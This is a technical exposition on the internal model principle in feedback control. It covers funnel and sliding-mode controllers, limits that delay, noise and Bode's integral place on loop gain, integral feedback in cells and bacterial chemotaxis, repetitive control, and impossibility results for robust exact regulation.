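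If the feedback gain $k$ has a fixed sign, the designer also needs to know whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. In our simple plant this is the sign of $b$, called the sign of the *high-frequency gain*. With the wrong sign, strong feedback drives the error away from zero. The controller can avoid this requirement by replacing $k$ with a function such as $k\sin k$. As $k$ grows, this function swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller tries both directions until one works. Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every such plant when this sign is unknown, and Nussbaum refuted the conjecture in the same year.

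The requirement of stable *internal dynamics* is harder to do without. It means that whatever else moves inside the plant must settle down by itself while the output is held in place. Consider

$$\dot y = \eta + u,\qquad \dot\eta = \eta + y.$$

To hold $y$ at zero, the controller must supply $u = -\eta$, but $\eta$ then grows exponentially from any nonzero starting value, and so does the input. No proportional gain stabilises this plant. *Performance funnels and tracking control* (Ilchmann and Ryan, 2008) calls a relative degree of 1, a positive high-frequency gain and stable internal dynamics "ubiquitous in the adaptive control literature".

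One funnel controller with fixed settings works for every plant in the class and every sufficiently smooth bounded reference. The designer doesn't need to know the plant's coefficients, its initial state or even how many state variables it has. The designer also doesn't need to know which process generates the reference, the essential information for an internal model. Berger and colleagues write that earlier work on adaptive tracking put an internal model in the controller, which made the controllers complicated and restricted the references they could follow.

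### The apparent contradiction

A funnel controller regulates a whole class of plants and contains no copy of the exosystem. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2020) points out that this looks like a counterexample to the internal model principle. The paper illustrates the principle with a Mississippi river pilot's advice to his apprentice, the young Mark Twain, to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes. The funnel controller does the opposite and acts only on current measurements.

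Funnel control does not contradict the internal model principle, because the principle applies only to exact regulation. If $\varphi$ is bounded, the funnel never narrows to zero, so the theorem on funnel control guarantees only approximate regulation. Berger and colleagues give the same explanation in their survey, and it agrees with the algebra of the linear case.

But the theorem on funnel control also allows a $\varphi$ that grows without limit, and then this explanation isn't available.

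### A funnel that narrows to zero

Let $\varphi(t) = t^2$, so the error must stay below $1/t^2$. The controller still keeps the error inside the funnel, so the error goes to zero. For plants of higher relative degree, the controller must also receive enough derivatives of the reference.

The abstract of *Asymptotic Tracking via Funnel Control* presents exact tracking as a surprise, because people had believed that funnel control could achieve only practical tracking. In *Controlled functional differential equations*, Ryan, Sangwin and Townsend (2009) had set out to treat approximate and exact tracking together, with a tolerance that may be zero.

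The formula for $u$ shows how a bounded input can do this. The input depends on the ratio $\varphi e$, which need not shrink when the error does. With the plant $\dot y = y + u$ and the reference $\sin t$, the ratio keeps swinging between roughly −0.71 and 0.71. The error peaks at about 0.007 near $t = 10$ and about 0.00007 near $t = 100$, when the gain varies between about 10,000 and 20,000. The controller still only amplifies the error, and its gain grows just fast enough to offset the error's decline.

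The controller achieves exact regulation without an internal model, even when the plant's coefficients change. This doesn't refute the theorem of Francis and Wonham, because their controllers have fixed matrices. Their proof requires the term $Ke$ to vanish along with the error, which follows only if $K$ stays bounded.

Treating $\varphi$ as part of the controller's state does not bring the funnel controller back under the principle. For an exponential funnel, for instance, $\dot\varphi = \varphi$, so the combined system has fixed equations, but its state grows without bound. The step from an error that tends to zero to a steady state with exactly zero error is valid only if motions are bounded. The funnel controller violates the assumption that everything in the controller stays bounded, whether or not $\varphi$ is counted as part of its state.

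Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan argue that a controller with an unbounded $\varphi$ isn't a "good regulator", the term used in Wonham's summary of the internal model principle. Their objection in their 2020 paper is numerical, because the controller has to multiply a quantity that grows without limit by one that tends to zero. A computer working in double precision can't distinguish two values near 1 that differ by much less than $10^{-16}$. A funnel that narrows like $e^{-t}$ reaches that width after about 37 units of time.

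The survey gives robustness as the reason instead. Disturbances with arbitrarily little total energy can push the error out of the funnel when $\varphi$ is unbounded. Outside the funnel, the formula above gives a negative gain, which drives the error further away.

These are good reasons not to build such a controller, and those who proposed it call it theoretically interesting but of limited practical use. But these reasons don't show that exact regulation needs a model, unless "good" control already excludes unlimited gain. An engineer who built one would have to stop narrowing the funnel at some width, which would make the regulation approximate again. Putting an internal model in series with the funnel controller can give zero error with a bounded gain, as in *Asymptotic tracking with prescribed transient behaviour for linear systems*.

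### Switching

Exact regulation without a model is also possible with a bounded $u$ and no growing quantity in the controller. Let the controller push with full force in whichever direction reduces the error:

$$u = 3\,\operatorname{sign}(e).$$

For the plant $\dot y = y + u$ and the reference $\sin t$, the error obeys $\dot e = (\cos t - \sin t) + e - 3\,\operatorname{sign}(e)$. The term in parentheses never exceeds 1.42 in size, so when the error is smaller than about 1.58, the switching term $-3\,\operatorname{sign}(e)$ outweighs the other two and pushes the error toward zero. An initial error of 1 reaches zero in less than two units of time and stays there. This is the simplest form of *sliding mode control*.

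The plant still needs an input once the error is zero, and the switch supplies it by flipping infinitely fast between 3 and −3. When the plant needs an input of 1, the switch spends two thirds of the time at 3 and one third at −3. The controller still relays the signal from the world, but now through the timing of the flips.

An ordinary differential equation can't describe such motion, because the right-hand side jumps at the point where the system stays. Theorists instead use differential inclusions, which allow a set of velocities at a point. At zero error, $u$ may then take any value between −3 and 3, and its actual value is the one that keeps the error at zero. Zolezzi and Bartolini (1996), in *Discontinuous feedback in nonlinear tracking problems*, give conditions under which discontinuous feedback laws achieve a prescribed kind of tracking in this setting.

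The linear proof relies on continuity, where the controller's direct response to the error, $Ke$, goes to zero as the error does. The switch breaks this assumption because its response has size 3 however small the error is, so its effective gain, $3/|e|$, grows without bound as the error shrinks. The shrinking funnel's response is continuous at any fixed time, but no single bound on its gain holds for all times. A vanishing error is guaranteed to leave the controller without a signal only if the response vanishes with the error at a rate that doesn't deteriorate over time, and neither design meets this condition.

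The range of signals that switching controllers can track exactly also rules out a hidden internal model. The controller in *A universal servomechanism for a class of nonlinear planar systems* uses adaptive discontinuous feedback to drive the error to zero for every reference that is bounded along with its first three derivatives. In its example, a Duffing system, which is a nonlinear oscillator, follows a signal from the Lorenz equations, a standard source of chaotic signals. A copy of the Lorenz equations inside the controller would help with this one reference. But an ordinary differential equation with $n$ state variables can generate only a family of signals, each determined by $n$ starting values, and no such family includes every smooth bounded signal.

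A real switch takes time to flip. If the delay is 0.01 units of time, the error in our example drifts by up to about 0.044 before the switch responds. The error therefore chatters around zero instead of staying there, like the temperature of a room with an on/off thermostat. A faster switch gives a smaller error, so this is practical regulation.

Engineers often replace the jump with a steep slope to avoid the chattering. If $u$ rises in a straight line from −3 to 3 as the error goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the controller acts near zero like a proportional controller with a gain of 300, and leaves an error of amplitude 0.0047. To restore zero error with a continuous control law, designers have added a servo-compensator, another name for an internal model. The abstract of *Robust universal servomechanisms with improved transient performance* reports that in earlier designs of this kind, achieving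 exact tracking usually made the transient response poor.

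## What a small error requires when gain is limited

Funnel controllers and switches keep the error small because their gain can rise as far as necessary. In most real loops the gain has a ceiling, and then a tolerance does put some constraint on the controller. To find it, take a linear loop with fixed settings and ask it to reduce the error at frequency $\omega$ to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what it would be without feedback. The sensitivity $S = 1/(1+L)$ must then satisfy $|S| \le \varepsilon$, so $|1+L| \ge 1/\varepsilon$. Since $|1+L|$ is at most $1+|L|$,

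$$|L(i\omega)| \;\ge\; \frac1\varepsilon - 1.$$

Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, derive the same inequality. An error of 10% requires a loop gain of at least 9, an error of 1% requires at least 99, and an error of 0.1% requires at least 999. In a stable loop, a gain of $1/\varepsilon + 1$ is always enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the required gain grows without limit, so the pole in the exact linear theorem is the limiting case of this inequality.

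For a positive $\varepsilon$, the inequality fixes the size of $L$ at one frequency and leaves open how the controller reaches it. One way is broad gain, which is large at every frequency up to some limit. A proportional controller works like this, and its designer only needs to know that the signal is slow enough. The other way is a narrow peak at the signal's own frequency. For a signal at 1 rad/s, the component

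$$\frac{2s}{s^2+0.02s+1}$$

has a gain of 100 at 1 rad/s, about 10 at 1.1 rad/s and 1.3 at 2 rad/s. If someone disconnects its input, it keeps ringing at very nearly 1 rad/s, and its amplitude takes 100 seconds to fall to 37%. It is an approximate internal model of the sinusoid. To build it, the designer has to know the frequency.

### Delay

High gain over a wide range of frequencies is often impossible because corrections take effect late. An example is the plant $\dot y(t) = u(t-0.1)$, an integrator whose input takes effect after 0.1 seconds, with the reference $\sin t$ and proportional control $u = ke$.

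A sinusoid at 15.7 rad/s has a period of 0.4 seconds. The integrator shifts it by a quarter of a period, and the 0.1-second delay shifts it by another quarter. Corrections at this frequency therefore arrive half a period late and reinforce the error they should cancel. Each trip round the loop multiplies the amplitude by $k/15.7$, so the oscillation dies out only if $k$ is below 15.7.

The ceiling on $k$ limits the accuracy at 1 rad/s. Even at the edge of instability, the error for $\sin t$ is 6.4% of the reference. That gain is impractical, because even a small disturbance would set off an oscillation that barely fades. At a gain of 8 the error is 12.6%, and at a gain of 5 it is 20%.

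Now add an undamped resonator to the gain of 5:

$$C(s) = 5 + \frac{2s}{s^2+1}.$$

The loop is stable, and the error for $\sin t$ goes to zero. The overall gain could triple before the loop started to oscillate at high frequency. The delay remains, but it only shifts a sinusoid in time, and feedback adjusts the resonator's phase until its output runs 0.1 seconds ahead of what the plant needs.

Proportional control cannot reduce the error below 6.4%, but some other controllers without an oscillator at 1 rad/s can. The controller $8 + 24/s$ combines a moderate gain with an integrator, keeps the loop stable, and leaves an error of 4.1%. At 1 rad/s the integrator only adds gain, since a sinusoid that slow is close to constant on the timescale of this loop.

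### Sensor noise and actuators

Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) lists two bad properties of feedback, that it can cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. The second follows from the identity $S + T = 1$, which holds at every frequency and which Chen's *Principles of Feedback Design* calls a fundamental constraint. Sensor noise reaches the output multiplied by $T = L/(1+L)$. Wherever $S$ is small, $T$ is close to 1, and the plant follows the noise as closely as it follows the reference.

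An internal model can't get round this. At the frequency where it makes $S$ zero, $T$ is exactly 1. It does let in less noise overall, because it needs that large gain only in a narrow band. For the plant $1/s$ without the delay, and noise that is equally strong at all frequencies, the variance of the output due to noise is proportional to

$$\frac k2 \quad\text{for } C = k, \qquad\qquad \frac k2 + \frac{c}{2k} \quad\text{for } C = k + \frac{cs}{s^2+1}.$$

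With $k = 5$ and $c = 2$, the noise variance is 2.5 with proportional gain alone and 2.7 with the resonator. The resonator removes the whole error at 1 rad/s and raises the noise variance by 8%. Reducing the error to 1% with proportional gain alone would require $k = 100$, which gives a variance of 50, twenty times the variance at $k = 5$.

High gain also amplifies the sensor noise that reaches the actuator. At a gain of 100, fast noise with an amplitude of 0.01 moves the actuator by about 1 unit in each direction, as much as tracking $\sin t$ requires. If the actuator can deliver at most 3 units, any error above 0.03 drives it to full force, and the controller then acts like a switch. Actuators also take time to move, which has much the same effect as a delay. Actuator limits also cause problems for controllers with internal models, because an integrator keeps accumulating error while the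 actuator is stuck at its maximum.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

One might hope that a cleverer controller could have large gain over a broad band and still be well behaved elsewhere. A theorem that grew out of Hendrik Bode's work on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s limits this. Suppose the loop is stable, no unstable pole of the plant cancels against a zero of the controller or the other way round, and $L$ is a rational function that falls off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequency. Then

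$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_j p_j,$$

where the $p_j$ are the poles of $L$ with positive real parts. Seron and colleagues prove the same formula for loops with a delay, in which case any fall-off is enough. If $L$ has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, and every band where feedback shrinks the error ($\ln|S| < 0$) must have a counterpart where feedback enlarges it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. Unstable poles make the right-hand side positive and the trade worse.

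If $L$ falls off only as $1/\omega$ and there is no delay, the right-hand side has an extra term, $-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\lim_{s\to\infty} sL(s)$. For the plant $\dot y = y + u$ with proportional control, the integral is $\pi - \pi k/2$, which falls without limit as $k$ rises. High-gain control looked easy in that example because the plant was of this exceptional kind. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much faster the closed loop is than the open loop. The example agrees, since its open-loop rate is 1 and its closed-loop rate is $k-1$.

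A loop could in principle spread the amplification thinly over a very wide range of frequencies, so the integral alone does not force a large peak in $|S|$. But at high frequency the plant model becomes unreliable and noise dominates, so designers make the loop gain small there. Seron and colleagues show that the amplification must then fit into the remaining band. As a rough illustration, suppose a stable plant has a delay and $|S|$ is close to 1 above 15 rad/s. Reducing the error to 1% requires an amplification area of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ for every rad/s of bandwidth.

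| Band in which the error is at most 1% | Smallest possible peak of $\lvert S\rvert$ elsewhere |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 rad/s wide | 1.03 |
| 1 rad/s wide | 1.4 |
| 10 rad/s wide | 10,000 |

A perfect resonator makes $\ln|S|$ go to minus infinity at its own frequency, but the area of this spike is finite, and small if the spike is narrow. Zero error at one known frequency can therefore use much less of the available area than a 1% error over a broad band.

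Some plants force amplification even if the designer requires no accuracy at any frequency. Chen shows that if the plant has an unstable pole at $p$ and a zero at $z$ with positive real part (a sign of unstable internal dynamics), then $|S|$ reaches at least $|z+p|/|z-p|$ at some frequency. The plant $\dot y = \eta + u$, $\dot\eta = \eta + y$, which no proportional gain could stabilise, has $z = 1$ and $p \approx 1.62$. More elaborate linear controllers can stabilise it, but each one amplifies errors at some frequency by a factor of at least 4.2.

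### A funnel and a model together

Designers can combine strong feedback with an internal model. In their paper adding an internal model to funnel control, Berger and colleagues simulate the funnel controller with and without an internal model of the reference. The plant is unstable, has relative degree 2, and must follow $2 + \sin(10\pi t)$. The error boundary narrows from 10 to 0.2 and stays there.

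In both runs the error stays within the boundary. Without the model, the error keeps oscillating and the gain oscillates with it. With the model, the error goes to zero and the gain varies less. The theorem covers every linear plant with the required structure, whatever its coefficients, but it guarantees that the error goes to zero only if one of the gain settings is "sufficiently large", and how large depends on the plant.

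In this design, the funnel controller should keep the error within the boundary even if the designer gets the reference's frequency wrong, because the plant and the internal model in series still belong to the class of systems it can handle. An accurate model is necessary only to reduce the error from 0.2 to zero. Berger and colleagues also expect the design to be less sensitive to noise, because the error stays further from the boundary, but they leave the proof to future work.

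### What an imperfect model buys

To find how wrong the model's frequency can be before the model stops helping, we vary the frequency of the reference, using the same plant $1/(s-1)$ and controller $11 + 10s/(s^2+1)$ as before. The controller's resonator is at exactly 1 rad/s. The errors below are percentages of the reference's amplitude.

| Reference frequency (rad/s) | With the resonator | With the gain of 11 alone |
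| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 14.1% |
| 1.01 | 0.28% | 14.1% |
| 1.1 | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 31.5% | 30.3% |

Close to 1 rad/s the error is proportional to the mismatch, so a model that is off by 10% still removes four fifths of the error. The resonator stops helping at $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$ rad/s and slightly increases the error above that. Adding it changes neither the unstable pole of $L$ nor the limit of $sL(s)$, so Bode's integral has the same value with and without it. The reduction in error around 1 rad/s is therefore offset by an increase at higher frequencies.

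A damped resonator has the right frequency but forgets. If its denominator is $s^2 + 0.02s + 1$, the error at 1 rad/s is 0.28%, the same as for an undamped resonator that is 1% off. In both cases the distance between the pole and the point $i\omega$ that represents the signal is 0.01. More generally, near a pole $q$ the loop gain is approximately $\rho/|i\omega - q|$ for some constant $\rho$, and when this is large,

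$$|S(i\omega)| \approx \frac{|i\omega - q|}{\rho}.$$

The error equals the model's inaccuracy divided by $\rho$, the strength with which the loop uses the model. Halving the tolerance therefore requires either a model twice as accurate or twice the $\rho$. If delay or noise limits $\rho$, then once that limit is reached, only a more accurate model can reduce the error further.

### Leaky integrators in cells

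Biological controllers have this problem in its simplest form. In a cell, an integrator's memory is usually the amount of some molecule. Qian and Del Vecchio, in *Realizing ‘integral control’ in living cells*, point out that every biomolecule becomes diluted as the cell grows, so the memory gradually fades. If dilution removes a fraction $\gamma$ per unit of time, the memory obeys

$$\dot u = ke - \gamma u$$

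instead of $\dot u = ke$. Its pole is at $-\gamma$ instead of 0. For a process whose output settles at $u$ plus a constant disturbance, the loop gain at zero frequency is $k/\gamma$, and the fraction of the error that remains is

$$S(0) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + k}.$$

Suppose a bacterium divides once an hour, so that $\gamma$ is about 0.012 per minute. About 10% of a disturbance remains when $k = 0.1$ per minute, and about 1% when $k = 1$ per minute.

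*Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response* contains the same expression in a model of how cells protect themselves from hydrogen peroxide. In the linear version, the cell makes antioxidants in proportion to the peroxide inside it. If dilution of the antioxidants is negligible, the internal peroxide level returns to exactly zero, however much peroxide is outside. With dilution at a rate $\mu'$, the internal level settles at a fraction $\mu'/(\mu' + K)$ of the external level, where $K$ combines the other rates in the model.

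A growing cell inevitably dilutes its contents, so bioengineers raise $k$. Del Vecchio (2026), in *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming*, calls this quasi-integral control. Making the controller's reactions $N$ times faster, with dilution unchanged, reduces the remaining error roughly in proportion to $1/N$. Qian and Del Vecchio prove that the error due to the leak becomes negligible if all the controller's reactions are much faster than dilution. In the formula for $|S|$, the model's pole is still at $-\gamma$, so the model is as inaccurate as before, but the loop gain is higher. Quasi-integral control is therefore practical regulation through high gain, although its designers start from the idea of an integrator. Qian, Grunberg and Del Vecchio (2018), in *Multi-Time-Scale Biomolecular ‘quasi-Integral’ Controllers for Set-Point Regulation and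 Trajectory Tracking*, extend the approach to varying signals and obtain an arbitrarily small tracking error under certain technical conditions.

The fast reactions have to subtract one quantity from another and accumulate the result. In the design that Del Vecchio describes, one enzyme switches a protein on and another switches it off, and the cell produces the second enzyme together with the regulated output. When both enzymes are saturated, meaning they have more protein than they can process, each one's speed depends only on how much of that enzyme there is. The amount of switched-on protein then accumulates the difference between the two speeds. If an enzyme is no longer saturated, its speed also depends on the amount of switched-on protein, which is another leak. *Robust and tunable signal processing in mammalian cells* reports this failure in an engineered circuit. The circuit's DNA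 became diluted as the cells divided, the enzymes moved out of saturation, and the controller got worse.

### How precise is bacterial adaptation?

The best-known biological application of the internal model principle concerns *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards food by tumbling less often when conditions improve. A sudden rise in an attractant suppresses the activity of a kinase, an enzyme that triggers tumbling. Over the following minutes the activity recovers, although the attractant is still there. The cell restores it by attaching methyl groups to its receptors when activity is too low and removing them when it is too high, so the number of methyl groups acts as an integrator's memory.

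Earlier theory and experiments had found that the recovery stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that the standard model of the pathway has integral control built into its structure. They also argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control.

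Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, used fluorescent proteins to measure how much of the kinase activity recovers. For every attractant they tested, adaptation became less precise as the initial stimulus got stronger. They attribute this mainly to receptors running out of free methylation sites, since each has only four or five. This defect differs from a leak because the memory works well until it is nearly full, and then can't store any more.

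In the simulations, lowering the precision to about 60% hardly slowed the bacteria's progress up a gradient but made them gather less tightly around the peak. At much lower precision, the cells swam almost without tumbling and could barely sense gradients. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a cell.

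These measurements make it harder to infer the pathway's structure from its performance. If we treat the pathway as a linear loop, 90% precision requires a loop gain of 9 and 60% requires 1.5, and feedback without an integrator can supply either. The robustness of the precision is better evidence for an integrator, because in a loop that relies on a gain of 9, halving the gain would nearly double the error. The most direct evidence in *E. coli* is biochemical, since biologists know which molecules store the integrator's value and which enzymes change it.

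### From performance to structure

This section derives what we can conclude about a linear controller with fixed settings when we know its performance and a bound on its gain but can't look inside it. The result is not an established theorem of control theory.

The loop-gain inequality gives the first part. If the error at $\omega_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and we know the plant's gain there, the controller's gain at $\omega_0$ is at least

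$$M = \frac{1/\varepsilon - 1}{|P(i\omega_0)|}.$$

This is compatible with a controller that has no state at all. To infer more, we also need to know how the gain changes nearby. Suppose that it is at most $M/2$ at a frequency $\delta$ away, that it never exceeds some bound $K$ at any frequency, and that the controller has $n$ state variables and is stable by itself. An extension of Bernstein's inequality to rational functions limits how steeply such a gain can change:

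$$\left|\frac{d}{d\omega}\,C(i\omega)\right| \;\le\; K\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|\mathrm{Re}\,q_j|}{|i\omega-q_j|^2} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{2K}{|i\omega-q_j|},$$

where the $q_j$ are the controller's poles. Since the gain drops by at least $M/2$ over a distance $\delta$, its slope is at least $M/(2\delta)$ somewhere in between. At that point at least one of the $n$ terms on the right must be $M/(2n\delta)$ or more, which puts a pole within $4n\delta K/M$ of it. The distance from $i\omega_0$ to the nearest pole is therefore at most

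$$\delta\left(1 + \frac{4nK}{M}\right).$$

When this number is small compared with $\omega_0$, the controller contains an approximate internal model. With its input disconnected, it can oscillate at nearly the signal's frequency, and the oscillation fades slowly. For the resonator with denominator $s^2 + 0.02s + 1$, the gain halves at a distance of 0.017, so the bound guarantees a pole within 0.16 of $i$. The actual distance is 0.01, so the bound is loose, but it still distinguishes the resonator from a relay.

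The drop in gain can be inferred from measured errors. If the error is 0.1% at one frequency and 3% at another close by, the loop gain is at least 999 at the first and at most about 34 at the second. If the plant's gain is nearly the same at both, the difference must come from the controller. By contrast, a proportional controller with a gain of 101 on the plant $1/(s-1)$ leaves nearly equal errors of 1.41% at 1 rad/s and 1.49% at 1.1 rad/s. Testing a controller on signals slightly different from the one it handles best is therefore more informative than measuring its best performance more accurately.

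The argument depends on the bound on gain. As $K$ grows relative to $M$, the guaranteed distance grows too, until it exceeds $\omega_0$ and excludes nothing. A gain that falls off gradually also doesn't imply a nearby pole. For example, the controller $8 + 24/s$ from the delay example has no pole near $i$, and its gain takes about 1.4 rad/s to halve. The derivation doesn't cover controllers whose settings change over time, such as funnel controllers.

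The number of state variables also matters. A controller could store the errors of the last hundred cycles and compare them with a stored sine wave. This would produce a sharp peak in its gain without any single slowly fading oscillation inside it. The factor $n$ in the bound allows for such designs. With a thousand state variables, the guaranteed distance is at least 4,000 times $\delta$.

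## When no finite controller can reach zero error

In the examples so far, the designer chose to tolerate some error. A designer who knew the signal's frequency could bring the error to zero by adding an undamped resonator. For some signals and plants, however, no controller with a finite number of state variables and bounded gain can reach zero error.

### Signals with infinitely many harmonics

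A signal that repeats with period $L$ is a constant plus sinusoids at $2\pi/L$, $4\pi/L$, $6\pi/L$ and so on, called its *harmonics*. A signal with corners or jumps has infinitely many harmonics. For example, a triangular wave that swings between −1 and 1 with period $2\pi$ contains sinusoids at $k = 1, 3, 5, \dots$ rad/s, with amplitudes $8/(\pi^2k^2)$. For exact regulation in a linear loop, the controller must have an eigenvalue at every frequency of the required input. The oscillator for each frequency takes two state variables, so the controller would need infinitely many state variables.

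A delay line supplies them all at once. It stores the last $L$ seconds of its own output, replays them, and adds the error:

$$v(t) = v(t-L) + e(t).$$

When the error is zero, the delay line repeats its last period forever, whatever its shape. Hara, Omata and Nakano (1986), in *Stability Condition and Synthesis Methods for Repetitive Control Systems*, write this model as $1/(1-e^{-Ls})$, which has a pole at every harmonic. The controller's state is a recording of one full period instead of a finite list of numbers. This scheme is called *repetitive control*, which *Dealing with periodic disturbances in controls of mechanical systems* traces to work by Inoue, Nakano and Iwai in 1981.

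The difficulty is stability, for which *Repetitive Control System* (1988) derives sufficient conditions. Suppose the delay line drives the plant through any other compensation the designer has added, and let $G$ be the combined gain of plant and compensation. From one period to the next, the loop multiplies the error near frequency $\omega$ by roughly $1/|1+G(i\omega)|$. This factor is the loop's sensitivity without the delay line, and it must be below 1 at every harmonic. But if $G$ falls off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$, Bode's integral implies that the sensitivity cannot be below 1 at every frequency. Any harmonic in the range where it exceeds 1 grows from period to period. With $G = 1/(s+1)^2$ and a period of $2\pi$, the harmonic at 2 rad/s grows by about 12% per period.

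A plant whose gain falls off more slowly does only slightly better. For $G = 1/(s+1)$, the factor is below 1 at every frequency but approaches 1 at high frequencies. An error at 10 rad/s takes about 47 periods to halve, and an error at 100 rad/s takes about 4,600.

The usual remedy is a low-pass filter inside the delay line, which removes the high harmonics before the line replays them. This stops them from building up, but it also means the line no longer models them. Suppose an ideal filter passes everything up to 9 rad/s unchanged, and the rest of the loop neither reduces nor amplifies higher frequencies. The error for the triangular wave then peaks at 4% of the wave's amplitude. A filter that passes ten times as many harmonics reduces the peak error to 0.4%.

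A digital delay line is already finite. With $N$ samples per period, it has $N$ state variables and $N$ poles, and it can't represent harmonics above half the sampling rate. Either kind of line can learn a waveform of any shape, but only at one fixed period. *A survey of repetitive control in varying frequency conditions* reports that even slight changes in the signal's frequency make performance much worse. This happens because a 1% error in the fundamental frequency shifts the tenth harmonic by a tenth of the spacing between harmonics.

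### Nonlinear plants change the signal

A nonlinear plant can require harmonics that the exosystem doesn't have. Take $\dot y = -y^3 + u$ with the reference $\sin t$. Zero error requires

$$u = \cos t + \sin^3 t = \cos t + \tfrac34\sin t - \tfrac14\sin 3t.$$

The exosystem oscillates only at 1 rad/s, but the controller also has to supply an oscillation at 3 rad/s. A regulator with a single linear oscillator at 1 rad/s can't do this without some error.

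Knowing the exosystem is neither sufficient nor always necessary for designing the controller. The plant can require the controller to produce a signal even when there is no exosystem. Suppose $\dot y = \eta + u$, where $\eta$ is the output of an oscillator inside the plant that runs by itself. Holding $y$ at zero takes $u = -\eta$, so the controller needs a model of that part of the plant. In other cases the designer doesn't need to know the exosystem. If the disturbance is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with $w_1 = \sin\omega t$ and $w_2 = \cos\omega t$, it always equals 1, so an integrator cancels it for every $\omega$. This cancellation is as fragile as the leak-free tank, since a slight change in either amplitude brings back an oscillation at $2\omega$.

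Bin and Marconi (2020), in *"Class-type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation*, give the general form of the problem. The required input $u^*$ and the plant motion $x^*$ that goes with it solve the nonlinear regulator equations

$$\dot w = s(w),\qquad \dot x^* = f(w, x^*, u^*),\qquad 0 = h_e(w, x^*).$$

The internal model has to generate $u^*$, which in general depends on both the exosystem's dynamics and the plant's remaining dynamics. Bin and Marconi conclude that the distinction between plant and exosystem loses its meaning for the designer. The earlier statement that an internal model copies the exosystem and not the plant therefore holds only for linear regulation.

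The controller itself may also add to the distortion. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022) point out in *Harmonic internal models for structurally robust periodic output regulation* that a nonlinear stabilizer, the part of the controller that keeps the loop stable, can change the signal that the internal model must generate. The designer then can't finish either the model or the stabilizer first, a problem control theorists call the chicken-egg dilemma.

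### Exact regulation of one known plant

If the plant is known exactly, a finite controller can still reach zero error. Bin and colleagues consider smooth plants with one input, one output, relative degree 1, a high-frequency gain that stays above some positive number, and stable internal dynamics. For every such plant, some continuous controller with finitely many state variables achieves exact regulation.

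Marconi and Praly, in *Practical Output Regulation without High-Gain*, describe how such a controller works. Its equations are

$$\dot\eta = F\eta + Gu,\qquad u = \gamma(\eta) + v,$$

where $v$ is a stabilizing correction that vanishes in the zero-error steady state. The first equation is a stable linear filter that keeps a fading record of recent inputs. If the exosystem has $r$ state variables and the plant's internal dynamics have $n$, then $2(r+n)+2$ filter variables are enough for this record to determine the required input. The function $\gamma$ computes that input from the record.

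The matrix $F$ must have sufficiently fast decay but is otherwise almost arbitrary, so it needn't resemble the exosystem or the plant. The controller still contains an internal model in the sense used so far, because when the correction is zero, the equation $\dot\eta = F\eta + G\gamma(\eta)$ generates the required input by itself. All the information specific to the signal is in $\gamma$, so the filter need not contain a recognisable copy of the exosystem.

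In this design, $\gamma$ fits only one plant. A small change in the plant changes the required input, and $\gamma$ is then wrong. Bin and Marconi call designs built around one specific input "fragile" for this reason.

### An impossibility result

It would be natural to hope for a better controller that stays exact when the plant changes slightly, as linear regulators do. Bin and Marconi mention an earlier conjecture that no finite-dimensional controller can do this in general. Bin and colleagues then proved a version of it, using this very simple system:

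$$\dot w_1 = w_2,\qquad \dot w_2 = -w_1,\qquad \dot x = w_1 + u,\qquad e = x.$$

The exosystem starts at $(0, 1)$, so $w_1 = \sin t$ and $w_2 = \cos t$. The required input is $-\sin t$, and a controller with one oscillator handles it exactly, even if the plant changes a little but stays linear. Now let the plant change to

$$\dot x = w_1 + q(w_1, w_2) + u,$$

where $q$ may be any continuous function whose values are small enough. The exosystem stays the same. According to the theorem, no controller with finitely many state variables and continuously differentiable equations keeps the error at zero for all such $q$, however tight the limit on the size of $q$.

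The proof compares two numbers. The first is the number of coefficients in the signals that the plant may require. Setting $q = 0.01\,(w_2^2 - w_1^2)$ adds $0.01\cos 2t$ to the disturbance, and setting $q = 0.01\,(3w_1 - 4w_1^3)$ adds $0.01\sin 3t$. Higher powers of $w_1$ and $w_2$ add higher harmonics. For any $N$, small functions $q$ can therefore produce every sufficiently small combination of a constant and $N$ harmonics, which has $2N+1$ independent coefficients.

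The second number is $m$, the number of state variables in the exosystem and controller together. While the error is zero, they run as a fixed system without input, so their starting state determines the controller's whole signal. The coefficients of this signal are a smooth function of $m$ numbers. By a theorem of Morse and Sard, the values of such a function have zero volume in a space of more than $m$ dimensions, so they can't fill a ball there. Covering all the combinations therefore requires $m \ge 2N+1$, which fails for large enough $N$. A controller with 20 state variables gives $m = 22$, so it already can't cover all combinations of 11 harmonics, which have 23 coefficients.

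Smoothness matters because a function that is only continuous can map a set onto one of higher dimension. For example, some continuous curves pass through every point of a square. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude controllers whose equations are continuous but not differentiable.

### Where exactness survives

The theorem depends on allowing a wide range of perturbations. Bin and colleagues list narrower classes for which exact regulation is robust, including the linear case and a known linear exosystem combined with plants whose equations are polynomials of a fixed degree. In the example with $y^3$, changing the coefficient of the cubic term changes the amplitude of the third harmonic but adds no new harmonics, so oscillators at 1 and 3 rad/s remain sufficient.

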